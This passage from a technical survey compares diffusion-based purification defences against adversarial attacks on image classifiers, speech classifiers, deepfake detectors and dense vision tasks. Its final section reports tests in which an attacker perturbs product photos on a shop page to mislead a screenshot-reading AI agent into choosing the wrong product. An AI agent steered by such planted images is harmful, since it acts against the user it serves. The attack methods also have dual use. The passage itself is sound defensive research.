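Here σ_t is the equivalent noise level at step t. At the purification step t*, c_t equals √ᾱ_{t*}, so the training input is a noised adversarial image. At step 0, c_t is zero and the input is the clean image. The training path is therefore a bridge between the two. With t* = 100 on the linear schedule, c_t falls from 0.95 at step 100 to 0.26 at step 50, so most of the perturbation should disappear in the first half of the reversal.

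Li and colleagues find δ by running three steps of PGD against the denoised estimate and a fixed classifier. They keep the random noise and the diffusion step the same throughout each training update, so they don't have to average the attack over many runs. They fine-tune a published diffusion model for 30,000 updates, about a tenth of its original training.

The next table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, with pixels in [0,1]. Both purifiers used five deterministic reverse steps.

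| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Best adversarially trained model on ℓ∞ | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |

ADBM was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations but also improved on DiffPure against the other two types. The gains are modest, and each figure has a reported spread of about two points. They are the best tested among these modifications, because the attack used 200 steps with exact gradients.

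ADBM loses some of the independence that made purification attractive, because its training requires choosing an attack and a classifier. Training without the classifier reduced average accuracy over the three attacks from 53.5% to 50.1%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%. Li and colleagues report that a purifier trained with one classifier protected two others about as well as purifiers trained for them, so each new classifier may not need its own purifier.

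They also prove that the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss. A single reverse step would recover the clean image if the loss were zero, but the loss cannot reach zero because several clean images can produce the same noisy one. The theorem also covers only the perturbations used in the training loss, and those from a new attack may not resemble them.

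### Fewer network calls

ADBM needs only one network call. Cutting its reverse steps from five to one lowered its average accuracy over the three attacks only from 53.5% to 52.8%. As with DiffPure, using fewer steps reduces accuracy very little when the sampler is deterministic.

NADD uses a newer type of diffusion model that needs fewer steps. *NADD* reports 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for the gradual schedule.

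DC originally made 200 network calls. Lin and colleagues cut this to four, which reduced the time to purify a web page once from 45.57 seconds to 1.05. Clean accuracy stayed the same, and accuracy under attack nearly did. The attackers in that comparison did not know about the purifier, so it does not show that the short version resists adaptive attacks equally well.

### Speech commands

A purifier can process sound as a waveform, the list of air-pressure values over time, or as a spectrogram, an image of the strength of each frequency at each moment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, using recordings of the spoken digits zero to nine. Their main defence, AudioPure, uses a diffusion model for waveforms. It adds noise to a recording over the first 3 of 200 diffusion steps, reverses those steps and passes the result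 to a classifier.

Under 100 steps of PGD, AudioPure had 84% accuracy against both ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.002 and ℓ2 changes of up to 0.253, measured on the waveform. Adversarial training scored 71% and 65%, and the undefended classifier almost zero. A purifier that worked on spectrograms scored 71% and 49%. Wu and colleagues suggest that converting a waveform to a spectrogram discards information. But adversarial training did better under a black-box attack, with 92% accuracy to AudioPure's 86%.

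The right amount of noise depended strongly on the size of the attack. These are AudioPure's accuracies in per cent under ten steps of PGD:

| ℓ∞ limit of the attack | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

Step 1 works best against the smallest attack but gives no protection against the largest. Step 5 is the safest choice across all four attack sizes, but it is ten points worse than step 1 against the smallest.

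The choice of reverse variance also mattered more than it does for images. When Wu and colleagues used β_t, the purified recordings still contained audible noise, so they switched to the smaller β̃_t, which the waveform model had used in training. The two variances differ most in the first few steps, and a purifier that starts at step 3 uses only those steps.

The 84% figure is probably too high. Wu and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which had made DiffPure look much more robust on images than it was. Averaging gradients over more random runs did not lower AudioPure's accuracy, but averaging does not correct errors in the gradients themselves.

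Certificates avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues used randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 and one denoising call per noisy copy, and certified 35% of recordings at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 21% at a radius of 1.0. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on noisy recordings were 33% and 14%.

### Detecting fake speech

Detectors of fake speech rely on faint traces left by speech-generating software. An attacker perturbs a fake recording so that the detector accepts it as real. A purifier used to counter this attack may erase those traces when it makes the recording sound more natural.

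Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, adjust the purification to each recording. Their method, DGAP, works in three stages:

1. Purify the recording lightly and measure how much the detector's score for "real" falls.
2. If the fall is below a threshold set on unattacked recordings, give the original recording to the detector.
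3. Otherwise, purify the original strongly and give the result to the detector.

Light purification is meant to disrupt an attack while barely affecting an ordinary recording. DGAP purifies spectrograms, so Kayhan and Yan could fine-tune an existing image model. They trained it on both real and fake speech, which should make it less likely to make fake speech sound real.

They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector mistakes fake speech for real as often as it mistakes real speech for fake. Lower is better. With AASIST, one of three detectors they tested, the results in per cent were:

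| Defence | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Smallest-change attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 61.92 | 49.42 | 46.50 |
| DiffPure, same strength for all | 4.11 | 9.17 | 10.42 | 5.75 |
| DGAP | 1.83 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 2.08 |

The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. Results were similar on a second detector, but on the third, DGAP's error rates under attack were still between 15% and 22%. Strongly purifying every recording did worse than DGAP, so much of the benefit comes from the light test in the first stage.

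An attacker who knows about this test can try to pass it. Under an adaptive ℓ∞ attack on AASIST, DGAP's error rate rose to 25.00%, compared with 26.67% for DiffPure and 16.67% for rounding the waveform values. DGAP sent a third of the attacked recordings to strong purification, down from 93%. Most of the others had a score change just below the threshold.

Even this test may be too easy, because it used only 20 attack steps of BPDA, another method that had overstated DiffPure's robustness. It also covered only 120 fake recordings, so DGAP's small advantage over DiffPure is not reliable.

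DGAP is too slow for live calls. With AASIST on an A6000 graphics card, it takes 8.23 seconds on average to process an unattacked recording and 45.46 seconds to process an attacked one.

### Segmentation, depth and image search

A classifier can give the right answer when much of a picture's detail is wrong, but other tasks need more of the detail to be correct. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, depth estimation predicts the distance to every point, and image retrieval has to find other pictures of the same building.

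Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, measured what denoising costs in these tasks when there is no attack. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with a small task-specific network on top. Each image received noise to step 10 or step 396 and then one call to a diffusion model. Step 396 is close to the heaviest standard noise level for smoothing. These are the results with the smallest version of DINOv2:

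| Task and measure | Original images | Denoised from step 10 | Denoised from step 396 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 94.89 | 95.54 | 80.60 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions (%) | 79.26 | 79.03 | 61.30 |
| Retrieval, mean average precision (%) | 84.46 | 83.82 | 62.03 |
| Depth, root mean square error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Light denoising barely reduced performance. Heavy denoising reduced classification accuracy by 15% of its original value, segmentation by 23% and retrieval by 27%, and increased the depth error by 44%. Using larger versions of DINOv2 did not prevent these losses, and the depth error of the largest rose by 57%. In one example, denoising removed a boat from the picture, leaving the segmentation empty.

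Light denoising gave little protection, though. With perturbations of up to 3/255 on pixels in [0,1], classification accuracy was 46.3% under PGD and 2.2% under an attack that also shifted, flipped and rescaled the image. Neither attack took the denoiser into account.

Heavy denoising withstood every attack that Belousov and colleagues tried, but the adaptive tests were weak because they used 50 steps with one random noise sample per step. When the attack always included heavy denoising, it failed even against an undefended system, which suggests that random noise had overwhelmed its gradients. An attack that averaged over many noise samples might succeed.

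### Agents that read web pages

Some AI agents decide what to click by looking at a screenshot, so anyone who supplies a picture for the page can try to influence that decision. Lin and colleagues tested purifiers with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. In one task, the agent had to find a product on a 960×540-pixel shop page with five product photos. In the other, TextVQA, it answered questions about text in photographs.

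Existing purifiers usually shrink the input to the size their diffusion model was trained on, here 256×256 pixels. This leaves a shop page with about an eighth of its pixels. Suppose two digits differ in ten pixels, black in one and white in the other. At step 400 of the linear schedule, the higher of DC's two noise levels, the difference between the digits is 5.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. After shrinking, the difference covers little more than one pixel and is at most 1.9 times the standard deviation. Large shapes survive because the noise averages out over their many pixels, but small print covers only a few.

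The training data probably make this worse, since the diffusion model learned from ImageNet photographs, which rarely contain small text. When noise makes a letter ambiguous, the model can replace it with a plausible texture or a different letter, and either may change the answer.

Lin and colleagues avoided shrinking images by purifying overlapping 256×256 tiles at full resolution. On TextVQA without an attack, DC with four network calls lowered accuracy by 35.7 points when they shrank the images first, and by 4.0 points with tiles. They got the 4.0-point loss by voting over 20 runs; when they averaged the scores of four runs instead, the loss was 10.8 points. Tiling worked less well with an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost about 26.5 points with tiles and 58.8 with shrinking.

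On the shop pages, the attacker changed pixel values in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such changes are visible, but people could still recognise the products. The table shows the accuracy lost on clean pages and the accuracy under attack, first when the attacker knew only the agent's model and then when the attacker also knew the defence.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Defence unknown (%) | Defence known (%) |
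|---|---|---|---|
| DC, four calls | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC, more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| One noise level, step 200 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |

The results for SSNI and DiffCAP against an attacker who knew the defence come from only 20 pages, compared with 60 for the others. On those 20 pages, SSNI's accuracy was 45.0% and DiffCAP's was 25.0% when the attacker did not know the defence.

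Estimating the noise level from the input did not help. A fixed level at step 175 matched SSNI's clean accuracy and kept 75.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. On attacked pages, SSNI set the level at about step 48 on average. The noise at that step has a standard deviation of 0.17 with pixels in [-1,1], while the attack can change a value by 0.50. SSNI's estimate hardly rose when the attacker used smooth, large-scale changes, which look much like ordinary image content. SSNI did far better against small perturbations of 8/255 on TextVQA, where it kept 84.7% accuracy, close to DC's 87.6%.

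DC's mask made little difference either. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack from 87.5% to 84.2%, which is within the margin of error, and the difference was only 1.6 points in a larger test on 273 other pages. Lin and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with an attacker who knew the defence. Against such an attacker, adding more noise outside the mask raised accuracy from 57.5% to 80.8%, which again suggests that the protection comes mainly from the overall noise level.

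After purification with DC, the product photo still contained 91% of a typical smooth perturbation's energy, yet the agent usually chose correctly. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 evidence that purification can restore a decision without restoring the original image.

Lin and colleagues found that purifying only the product photos lowered accuracy on clean pages about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything except the photos lowered it by less than one point. The agent needs to read the photos and the attacker alters them, so the purifier has to work on exactly the pixels where mistakes matter most.

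The adaptive attack used exact gradients through every denoising call but averaged only two noise samples per step. On 20 pages, a longer attack with a restart lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and DC's by 2.5. The purifiers' figures in the last column are therefore upper bounds on their robustness, and the fixed-level purifier's figure is probably well above the true value.
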